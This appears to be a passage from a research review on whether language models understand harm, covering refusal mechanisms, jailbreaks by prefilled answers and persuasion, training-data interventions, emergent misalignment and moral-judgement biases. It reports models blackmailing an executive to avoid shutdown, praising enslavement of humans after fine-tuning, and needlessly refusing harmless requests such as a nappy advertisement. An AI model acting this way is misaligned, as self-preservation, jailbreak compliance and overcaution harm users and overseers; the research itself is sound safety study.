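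A few words can cause a shift of this size. In the example, the odds of a careful assistant rather than a henchman go from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171. By Bayes' rule, an introduction has that effect if it is 171 times as likely to appear before a careful assistant's words as before a henchman's. That isn't implausible for a sentence about polite and helpful answers, since few stories introduce a criminal's accomplice that way.

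The way researchers generate answers can make the jump in refusals look larger than it is. Kissane and colleagues always had the model produce its most probable next token. With that setting, a model that gives refusal a 14% chance will nearly always comply, and one that gives it a 90% chance will nearly always refuse. If the Pythia test used the same setting, a 13% refusal rate means roughly that refusing was the most likely opening for 13 of the 100 requests. A moderate shift in the probabilities could then have made refusing the most likely opening for the other 87 too.

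The numbers in the example are invented, and no one has identified a henchman character inside Pythia. The account also needs a third character, because many of Pythia's refusals under the longer prompt gave inability as the reason, which sounds more like an assistant who is out of his depth than a careful one. Refusing 100% of harmful requests would also be less impressive if Pythia had begun to refuse harmless ones, such as a request for a recipe, just as often. Showing that the new prompt made the model more sensitive to harm would require its refusal rate on harmless requests with the same introduction.

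Still, the account explains why base models are easy to manipulate. A flattering description of the speaker changes which character the model predicts, even though it is no reason to give or withhold instructions for a crime. Someone who wants more refusals can use the same weakness, as the test with the polite introduction shows.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Even the first tokens of an answer can serve as the introduction. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3, using 200 unsafe requests and 250 similarly worded safe ones. They supplied the first tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest. A separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

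When the answer began "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both unsafe and safe requests, including a question about how to stop a running Python program. Two openings contained the same everyday word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, yet 42.4% of the answers to unsafe requests were harmful with one and 0.2% with the other.

The safer opening led the model to reason about the request before answering, in one example calling it "a serious and illegal question". With the other opening, the model went straight into instructions. Wang and colleagues had picked the safer opening because it improved the model's mathematics. On the safety test, it also brought the base model's pattern of refusals closer to that of the finished assistants.

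Punctuation gives no reason to help a criminal, so this is an almost purely a matter of manipulability. A lack of grounding does not easily explain the difference, because the same parameters, with the same contact with the world, produced both results. The model could recognise an illegal request when the opening of its answer led it to consider the request at all.

The mathematics experiments suggest that an opening has such a large effect because of the text that followed it in training, whatever the opening itself means. Wang and colleagues took the word that begins most of the worked reasoning in Olmo's later training data, replaced it throughout that data with "chicken", and trained the model again. Starting an answer with "chicken" then raised accuracy on a set of problems to 37.2%, from 2.4% without the change. The model still used the word to mean a bird in sentences about dinner.

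For refusals, they compared the model's internal activity while answering with its activity on training documents, rather than repeating the same experiment. The opening "I'm sorry" moved the activity towards its pattern on documents containing refusals, as expected. The two near-identical openings had opposite effects on harmful answers, but both moved the activity towards its pattern on worked reasoning, so this measure doesn't explain why their effects differed.

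In the same study, fixing the first two tokens of the base model's answers raised its accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning had changed the model's predictions most at the first two tokens and had made the useful opening much more common. If safety training works partly in the same way, it makes a careful opening more likely without teaching the model much about harm. These results fit the idea that post-training selects one character from the many that a base model can already play. But companies' full post-training has more stages than the version tested here and may also add abilities.

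### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so this comparison can't distinguish a direction that represents harm from one that represents refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by examining the harmful requests that chat models accept and the harmless ones they refuse.

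They recorded internal activity in two Llama chat models and one Qwen chat model at the last token of the user's request, and again a few tokens later, after the markers that separate the request from the model's answer. When a model went on to accept a harmful request, its activity resembled that for other harmful requests at the first point, but that for accepted harmless requests at the second. When a model refused a harmless request, its activity resembled that for other harmless requests at the first point, but that for refused harmful requests at the second. Activity at the first point therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, and activity at the second reflected whether the model would refuse it.

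To check that these were two separate concepts, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also a word used to refuse. Adding the direction from the first point made the models switch to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If both directions represented the same concept, they would have affected the answer in the same way.

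Some jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal while the model's activity still indicated that the request was harmful. Further training that made the models comply with harmful requests also left the harmfulness measure almost unchanged.

Persuasion sometimes worked differently. Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that the models had accepted after someone rewrote them with persuasive arguments. The harmfulness measure still classified 42% of these as harmful in Llama 2, 65% in Llama 3 and 75% in Qwen 2, compared with 91% to 100% of requests that had succeeded with the help of a meaningless string of characters. So persuasive wording seems to have changed how the models classified many of the requests, which is closer to what steps 3 and 4 predict. The measure is rough, since it is based on whether a model's activity is nearer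 to the average for harmful or for harmless requests, and some of the rewritten requests may look less harmful to people too.

All three models were chat models, so the study doesn't establish that base models represent harm and refusal separately. Together with the appendix by Arditi and colleagues, it suggests that base models already respond to harmful text when nobody in it is about to refuse, and that later training connects that response more firmly to refusal. Zhao and colleagues propose tracking the harmfulness direction through training, which would test this directly.

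### Writing harmful text and recognising it

Orgad and colleagues asked what a model needs in order to produce harmful answers. They searched for parameters that contributed strongly to such answers but little to ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. In three chat models, removing about one parameter in 100,000 or fewer greatly reduced harmful output, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. Writing malware, hate speech and instructions on hurting people depended partly on the same parameters.

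The altered models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the dangers. But they became more cautious in general, and the altered Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. A tendency to refuse doesn't explain the whole effect, since harmful output also fell when the models couldn't refuse.

The separation was much weaker in most base models. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1, Orgad and colleagues could cut harmful output by 92% while losing at most five percentage points on a trivia test. In the base version, they could cut it by only 47% under the same limit. For Olmo 3, the reduction was 37% after the main stage of pretraining, 82% after training on example answers, and 98% after training on preferences between answers. The Qwen base models were already above 90%, which is another reason to suspect that their pretraining included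 some of the training that usually comes later.

The pretraining loss treats harmful and harmless text alike, so it makes sense that a base model would use the same parameters to produce both. Post-training seems to change the model beyond adding refusals. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of training may matter as well as its content, but one version of Mistral that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training showed little separation between the parameters used for harmful and harmless text once its refusals were disabled.

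Recognition and refusal were partly linked. When Orgad and colleagues removed parameters tied to refusal, the models also got worse at explaining harm. One Qwen model wrote fluent but absurd explanations, such as that a request about pirated software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. In Llama, they found no set of parameters whose removal damaged only harm detection. As they removed more parameters, detection, trivia scores and the coherence of the model's writing declined together. This would be expected if Llama had learned to recognise harm while learning to predict language. In Qwen, however, they could remove detection and leave most other abilities intact.

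## Changing the training text to change how a model treats harm

Some base models seem to have learned to refuse from chatbot text that got into their pretraining data by accident. Three teams have since added similar text on purpose, while still training their base models only to predict the next token. If the prediction objective itself kept a model from treating harm sensibly, changing the text shouldn't help, because the objective stays the same.

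### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter base models on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only what the text contained about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most documents about AI, including fiction about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. These made up about 1% of the total. The AI misbehaves in the third model's added documents and behaves well in the fourth model's, and the documents explain why it rejected the alternative. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as news articles, lectures, research papers and film plots.

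The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option, and a prompt telling the model that it was an AI assistant. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows the percentage of the time that each base model chose the bad option. Tice and colleagues had generated about 2,800 matching documents of each kind for every scenario in the first column of results, and none for those in the second.

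| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Each scenario appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% and the 51% in the third row therefore seem to reflect little preference between the options, rather than a preference for misconduct. The fourth model clearly did learn something, and it hadn't just memorised answers, because it also did well on scenarios without matching documents.

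But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the scenarios and their options, and the scenarios often repeat the same kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving developers or seeking power. A model might score well in both columns by following a rule like "choose the option in which the AI defers to people", without understanding what goes wrong when an AI doesn't defer. The scenarios are also more about control over AI than about injuries to people. Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and the added documents contained many examples of how one behaves. On the view that a base model can play many characters, those documents made a well-behaved assistant the most likely one.

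The effect persisted after all four models had been through the same post-training as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the fourth model chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. These results may understate what post-training can do, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by users, such as requests for toxic content. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary model, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress conduct that a model already represents clearly.

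The timing of the good documents mattered less than one might expect. Adding about 500 million tokens of them only in the last 1% of base-model training led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. 500 million tokens is very little text for teaching a model about harm from scratch, but it may be plenty for teaching it how AI assistants behave.

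Models trained with the good documents averaged between 45% and 47% on seven capability tests, down from 49%. When the documents were present throughout training, the score on everyday physical reasoning dropped from 66% to 55%. That drop matters because a model needs this kind of knowledge to foresee a burn or a fall. Tice and colleagues could do only one run of each model, so some of the decline may be chance.

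### Rewriting the harmful parts of the web

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 to explain what was sensitive about their subject. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then turned the dialogues into short articles that they called moral education. They also put a special tag in harmful passages, which a program could later use to steer the model away from similar text.

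Base models with 1.7 billion parameters were given the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The model trained on ordinary data produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on the new data.

Maini and colleagues also added the components of the training data one at a time. They gave every model the same safety training and then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

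| Pretraining data | Complied, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 |

The model trained only on the safest documents did worst. The difference from ordinary text is small and could be noise, but training only on safe documents evidently didn't protect the model. This gives some support to a modest version of the argument, that a model that has learned less about harm is easier to lead into it. It doesn't support blaming prediction for that lack of knowledge, because the models trained on more text about harm also learned by prediction.

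By Maini and colleagues' own figures, moral education produced a gain of 5.1 percentage points, less than the 8.5 from refusals. They nevertheless credit moral education with the largest gain and suggest that the model "begins to internalize principles". Each step also added more text about safety, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explaining why something is wrong from the effect of training on more safety text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), introducing such data earlier produced more helpful answers but slightly more needless refusals.

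Needless refusals are a good clue to what a model has learned. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the assistant that Maini and colleagues had released. It refused to write an advertisement for a comfortable nappy, on the grounds that it couldn't promote products related to children. It also refused to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the request was culturally inappropriate. The nappy example suggests that the model had probably learned that mentions of children are often followed by a refusal. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in needless refusals on their own test, which used harmless requests about sensitive topics.

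### A verdict after every hundred words

Li and colleagues' own method leaves the web text as it is and adds safety labels. After every hundred words or so, they inserted a small classifier's label for the preceding passage, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an "Unsafe" label, they also inserted an end-of-document marker so that the model would learn to stop there.

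They then gave base models the openings of harmful texts. A model trained on plain text completed them harmfully 9.89% of the time. The rate was 2.92% with verdicts in the training text, and 1.01% when each verdict came with a short hint about what the next passage would say. The ordinary model in Maini and colleagues' experiment scored 44% on prompts from the same source, despite having the same number of parameters, so comparisons between papers are not very informative.

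Some of the improvement may come from the model stopping once it judges its own text unsafe. In one example, a user asked the finished assistant how to break into a car. The model wrote a garbled sentence about plastic parts, judged it unsafe and wrote nothing more. But the verdicts also improved recognition of harm. The assistant trained on verdicts in both stages caught 91% of harmful answers written by other models, compared with 80% for one trained on verdicts only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Web text covers many more situations than a set of safety examples does. However, the model was still learning to reproduce another program's judgements, presumably including its mistakes.

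The protection depended on whether post-training also included verdicts. Li and colleagues attacked their assistants by writing the first 20 characters of a harmful answer for them, a cue that gives no reason to comply. An assistant trained without any verdicts went on to produce harmful content 64% of the time. Adding verdicts only in pretraining, across 100 billion tokens of annotated text, made no difference, with a rate of 65%. Adding them only in post-training lowered the rate to 18%, and adding them in both stages lowered it to 7%.

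To test whether removing harmful text would be enough, the same team trained a model on text about invented drugs. The text listed each drug's effects. For safe effects, the text also stated which drug to take to get the effect. For unsafe effects, Li and colleagues removed all of these reverse answers, since they would tell a poisoner what to use, and later trained the model to refuse requests for them. The model could still work out the answers, and gave them 31% of the time when the attacker wrote the first word or so of the reply, and 43% of the time after some harmless fine-tuning.

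Removing every mention of unsafe effects from the training text brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. A nurse trying to avoid a dangerous drug combination needs the same fact as a poisoner trying to use it. Understanding harm, in the sense of knowing what causes it, therefore doesn't protect a model from misuse, and a model that understood pharmacology better could reveal more dangerous information.

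### Bad code and broad harm

A small amount of training text can also make a model more harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Each answer in the training set was code with an unmentioned security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to say that AI should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave answers of this kind 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The team first reported the effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

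Other groups have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations for extreme sports. But a team at OpenAI found that the effect appeared only when at least three-quarters of the training examples were bad, and that a little further training on good examples largely reversed it.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they put the questions inside a program for a website. It then gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did in the same setting, while a copy of the base model trained on secure code rarely did. The rates are uncertain, because an answer such as a pop-up window saying "join my cult" is both a security flaw and a sinister message. Still, post-training can't be the only source of the effect.

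One explanation is that the model has a general concept of harm, and that training it to do one harmful thing makes it more harmful in general. If the model didn't connect insecure code with dangerous advice, training on the first shouldn't have led to the second. The best evidence for this explanation is a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaw, for instance to use it in a class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, so the difference must have come from what the code did to the person asking for it. For the original training to cause broad misalignment, the model had to register both the flaw and that the user didn't want it.

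However, the model may have generalised a character more than an idea of harm. A stock villain would admire Nazis and want humans enslaved, but someone who had merely stopped caring about data theft would have no particular reason to. The OpenAI team found that training on insecure code strengthened an internal feature they named a "toxic persona", which was then active on questions unrelated to code. The reversal was also far from complete, since the models still usually refused openly harmful requests.

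The other explanation is that a model's conduct depends only loosely on whatever ideas it has. This would explain how 6,000 snippets of code could undo so much of GPT-4o's safety training. Superficial cues also mattered, since the fine-tuned model misbehaved more often when it had to write its answer in a format used by programmers. Betley and colleagues got similar results from lists of numbers that a model had produced under instructions to be evil. The most sinister content in those lists was numbers like 666, and the effect was again strongest when the questions resembled the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that lists written by a misaligned copy of GPT-4.1 could still cause misalignment after researchers removed 666 and 33 other numbers with bad associations, even though a reader would find nothing about harm in what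 was left.

The two explanations are compatible, because the first is mainly about recognising harm and the second about being averse to it. A model could distinguish wronging a user from helping one and still have a disposition that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change. That would be a serious weakness, but not quite the one in step 5, because talking to a model doesn't change its parameters as fine-tuning does. The good documents that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment.

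Models altered in this way also describe themselves differently. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on correct versions. They scored how harmful the models' answers were from 0 to 1, and asked the models in several ways whether they were, for example, harmless or harmful.

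| Models | Harm in answers | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Retrained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of their own alignment, but the trivia models may have a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to answer every question wrongly would say "harmful" when asked whether it is harmless or harmful, since that is the wrong answer for an ordinary assistant. This would also explain why retraining on correct trivia improved the models' self-descriptions much more than their behaviour. The insecure-code models are harder to explain this way, because they were not trained to give false answers and their self-ratings stayed close to their behaviour. They seem to apply the word "harmful"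 to themselves with some accuracy, which requires a concept of harm that covers more than code.

### Good examples and good reasons

A few thousand bad examples can make a model worse in general, and Anthropic's researchers have also tested whether good examples can make one better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations like those in the test scenarios, such as the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped. The average rate of misconduct across scenarios of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

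The rate fell much more when they changed what the assistant said while behaving well. For a second set of transcripts, they instructed the model that wrote the answers to think about honesty, rules and its own uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant resisted the temptation, as in the first set, but now it tended to discuss why. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of the same material lowered it to about 1%.

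A far smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the AI in them faces no temptation. In these conversations, a user has an ethical problem, such as being able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around some oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues did not have Claude revise each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

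They also used a method close to pretraining, in which they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI, then on a small amount of ordinary chat. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described only difficult conversations.

These results are evidence against the idea that the models misbehaved because they couldn't recognize harm. In one transcript from before the training on advice, the model wrote that using the executive's affair "could be considered blackmail", but did it anyway because being shut down would end its mission. After the training, a model in the same position called the threat manipulative and unethical, and decided to comply with the shutdown. Both models recognized that the threat was wrong, but the trained model gave that more weight in its decision.

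A model can learn to write about integrity before choosing the honest option, just as it can learn to apologise before refusing. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without taking it in. They found that models which recalled it better also blackmailed less, which is encouraging, but more training would improve both even if one didn't cause the other. Other findings suggest that good behaviour depends partly on a particular character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the harm was the same. Even after the new training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

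Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training directly on the temptations makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than its successor, Opus 4.5. Training on the advice conversations generalized better, since the resulting model did best on a broader automated test of misconduct. The researchers admit they don't fully understand why their methods work.

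### Telling understanding from imitation

The pretraining experiments show that a model can come to handle harm better by predicting text, but most of the improvement seems more likely to come from better imitation than from better understanding. Adding documents about good assistants only late in training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and a habit of checking for harm stopped working as soon as post-training left it out. The main sign of better understanding is the improved recognition in Li and colleagues' experiment. None of the three teams set out to distinguish imitation from understanding, and higher safety scores can't distinguish them, because a model that imitates and a model that understands would both improve after training on good examples. The two should behave differently in cases where the examples give no guidance.

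Researchers could leave one kind of harm out of the added text. For example, the refusals, verdicts and moral explanations could cover everything except carbon monoxide, while the ordinary web text still included the chemistry and the accident reports. The researchers could then ask the model where in the cellar to put a petrol generator so that it won't wake the lodger who sleeps there. A model that applies its new caution to what it learned about exhaust fumes from the web text should object. It should also help put the same generator in an open yard, which would show that it doesn't object to generators in general. If the added text made the model object equally often in both cases, the model would only have learned to refuse more.

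A second test would change the facts and keep the wording the same. Li and colleagues' world of invented drugs comes close, but they chose at random which effects counted as unsafe, and in one of their examples the forbidden effect is better regulation of blood sugar. A model can learn such a list, but the list doesn't depend on what is harmful. A better version would describe what each drug does to the body without labeling it safe or unsafe. The researchers would train the model to refuse to help poison people with some of the drugs, then ask it about giving someone a drug it had never seen in a refusal. In half of the cases, they would state earlier in the text that the intended recipient has a condition for which this drug is the standard treatment. If the model helped in those cases and refused in the others, and neither flattery nor a ready-made opening changed its answers, it would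 be hard to argue that it was only copying careful text.

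## Moral verdicts that change with the wording of the question

If a model bases its advice on the facts of a case, it should give the same advice whichever way round someone asks the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that four widely used assistants often did not. They also compared one of these assistants with its base model, so their study bears directly on whether next-token prediction causes this inconsistency.

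### One dilemma asked four ways

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* explains the problem with a dilemma. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Both versions offer the same two options, so anyone who says no to one should say yes to the other. A tendency to say no to both is a yes-no bias.

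Omission bias is a preference for the option that involves doing nothing. If you are already on the call, doing nothing means staying on it, but if the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, doing nothing means continuing to help. The table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer.

| Question | Always helps | Never changes course | Always says no |
|---|---|---|---|
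| On the call: do you leave it to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: do you stay on it? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate: do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

Yes-no bias is always a mistake, because the third respondent's answers contradict each other. Omission bias is more debatable. Many people, including some philosophers, think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a reluctance to act can come from a moral principle. But *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, which that principle doesn't explain.

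In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, and to 285 people chosen to represent the US population. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as those about assisted suicide and whistle-blowing. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, for example by asking whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Unlike the people, they also tended to answer "no".

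In the other nine problems, the models were more altruistic than people, almost entirely because of cases where the altruistic option was to do nothing. 404 Media gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in the job, they chose it 99.25% of the time on average.

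The second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas to test for the two biases more carefully. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models showed both biases again. Among the 491 people in the third study, changing whether "yes" or "no" meant recommending an action shifted the answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. For the four models, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. At the top of that range, a model might recommend an action 33% of the time when recommending it means saying "yes", and 67% of the time when it means saying "no".

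This is a clear case of manipulability as defined here. Reversing a question gives no reason to change the advice, and nobody reading the question would notice any pressure in it. Someone who wanted a chatbot to approve of staying on the call would only need to ask "Should I leave?" rather than "Should I stay?"

### The same Llama before and after chat training

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which psychologists had fine-tuned on about ten million answers people gave in 160 psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

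If predicting text caused the biases, the base model should have shown them, because it had learned only by predicting text. The chat version had the same pretraining and acquired its biases afterwards. Llama 3.1's pretraining text runs to the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, so it probably includes some assistants' answers. But this contamination can't easily explain the difference between the two versions, because it would have pushed the base model towards the assistants' biases and made the versions more alike.

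A model that answered at random would also show neither bias, because it would say "yes" and "no" equally often to every question. Base models answer direct questions poorly, so the finding needs evidence that this one's answers depended on the dilemmas. Random answering is a less likely explanation for Centaur, which was trained to predict human choices. The title of Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi's *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) is still a fair warning about the base model. Cheung and colleagues claim only "some evidence" that chatbot fine-tuning produced the biases.

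Maier blamed the tuning with human ratings. Raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, so they could easily miss a yes-no bias. "No, stay on the call" may look sensible, as may "No, go and help" in reply to the opposite question, but no rater sees the two together. Raters may also prefer cautious answers, which would favour both inaction and the word "no". This second suggestion is a guess, because comparing finished models can't show which part of Meta's post-training was responsible.

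### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They measured 32 cognitive biases and found that models' patterns of bias depended more on pretraining than on later instruction tuning.

Thirty of the tests came from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that contains something irrelevant. In a test of anchoring, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of a budget to allocate to a given purpose. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model gives higher figures after the second prompt, the number has biased it. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

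Itzhak and colleagues first tested how much chance affected the bias scores of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model three times on its usual instruction data, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Chance had a moderate effect. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another, but averages over the three seeds resembled the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions (correlations of 0.49 and 0.59).

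OLMo's usual instruction data was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. They then trained each model on each collection, which gave four combinations, again with three seeds for each. The two models trained on Flan should resemble each other if biases come from the instructions, while the two versions of OLMo should resemble each other if biases come from pretraining.

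Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between the points. Models with the same pretraining were on average 1.18 apart, compared with 1.33 for models with different pretraining. The distance was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but sharing it brought two models only about 11% closer together, so calling it the "primary cause" somewhat overstates its effect.

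The models also differ in more than their pretraining text. T5 has a different architecture and learned by filling in gaps rather than by predicting the next token. A second comparison is more relevant to step 1 because both of its base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, learned by next-token prediction. Itzhak and colleagues looked at versions of each that other developers had fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. Here too, the models grouped by pretraining.

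The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The next table gives Itzhak and colleagues' scores for the base models and the developers' fine-tuned versions. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a better gamble. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the tests measured it separately for valid and invalid arguments.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
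|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models were close to unbiased on these three tests, as Cheung and colleagues' base model was on theirs, and the large scores appeared only after fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to have determined which direction the bias would take. In the first two rows, most versions of OLMo still scored negative and most versions of T5 still scored positive, even when fine-tuned on the other model's instructions. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out.

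Cheung and colleagues kept pretraining fixed and varied the training that followed. This can show that chat training makes a difference, but it can't rule out a latent bias in Llama that another company's base model would lack. Testing for that would require putting a different base model through Meta's post-training. Itzhak and colleagues tested only instruction tuning, whereas Maier suspects the tuning with human ratings that usually comes after it.

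The two groups also mostly studied different biases. Those that Itzhak and colleagues name include status quo bias, which is related to omission bias, but not a pull towards the word "no". It would be unsurprising if some biases came from pretraining and others did not. People are swayed by framing, such as whether they are given a survival rate or a fatality rate, and their writing reflects this, so a model that predicts their writing well should pick up the same bias. But the people in Cheung and colleagues' studies had no comparable leaning towards "no" for a model to pick up.

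### Verdict, word and position

A model that answers "no" when asked whether it approves of an act may disapprove of the act, or it may just tend to say "no" or to choose whichever answer comes last in "yes or no". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about those choices could not be upheld.

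*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the three explanations. Huang used 19 of Cheung and colleagues' scenarios word for word and adapted one more. The 20 scenarios include a lifeboat, a ransom and an assisted suicide. After each, he asked either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a course of action. He also varied the order of the two answers, and in some prompts replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B.

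In half of those prompts A means yes, and in the other half it means no. A model that tends to choose A regardless of its meaning will therefore give each verdict equally often, and the tendency cancels out when the answers are averaged. A model that tends to reject whatever someone puts to it will choose whichever letter means no, so averaging does not remove that tendency.

Huang scored each pull from −1 to 1 as 2P − 1, where P is the probability of the answer in question. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the approve and oppose questions, so it says "yes" half the time and scores 0. In the first version of the paper, released in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.52 without reasoning, meaning it said "yes" 24% of the time. With A and B in place of "yes" and "no", the pull towards a negative verdict was −0.16 (±0.20). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pull of the words was −0.22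 and the pull of the verdict was 0.00. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models showed hardly any pull of either kind.

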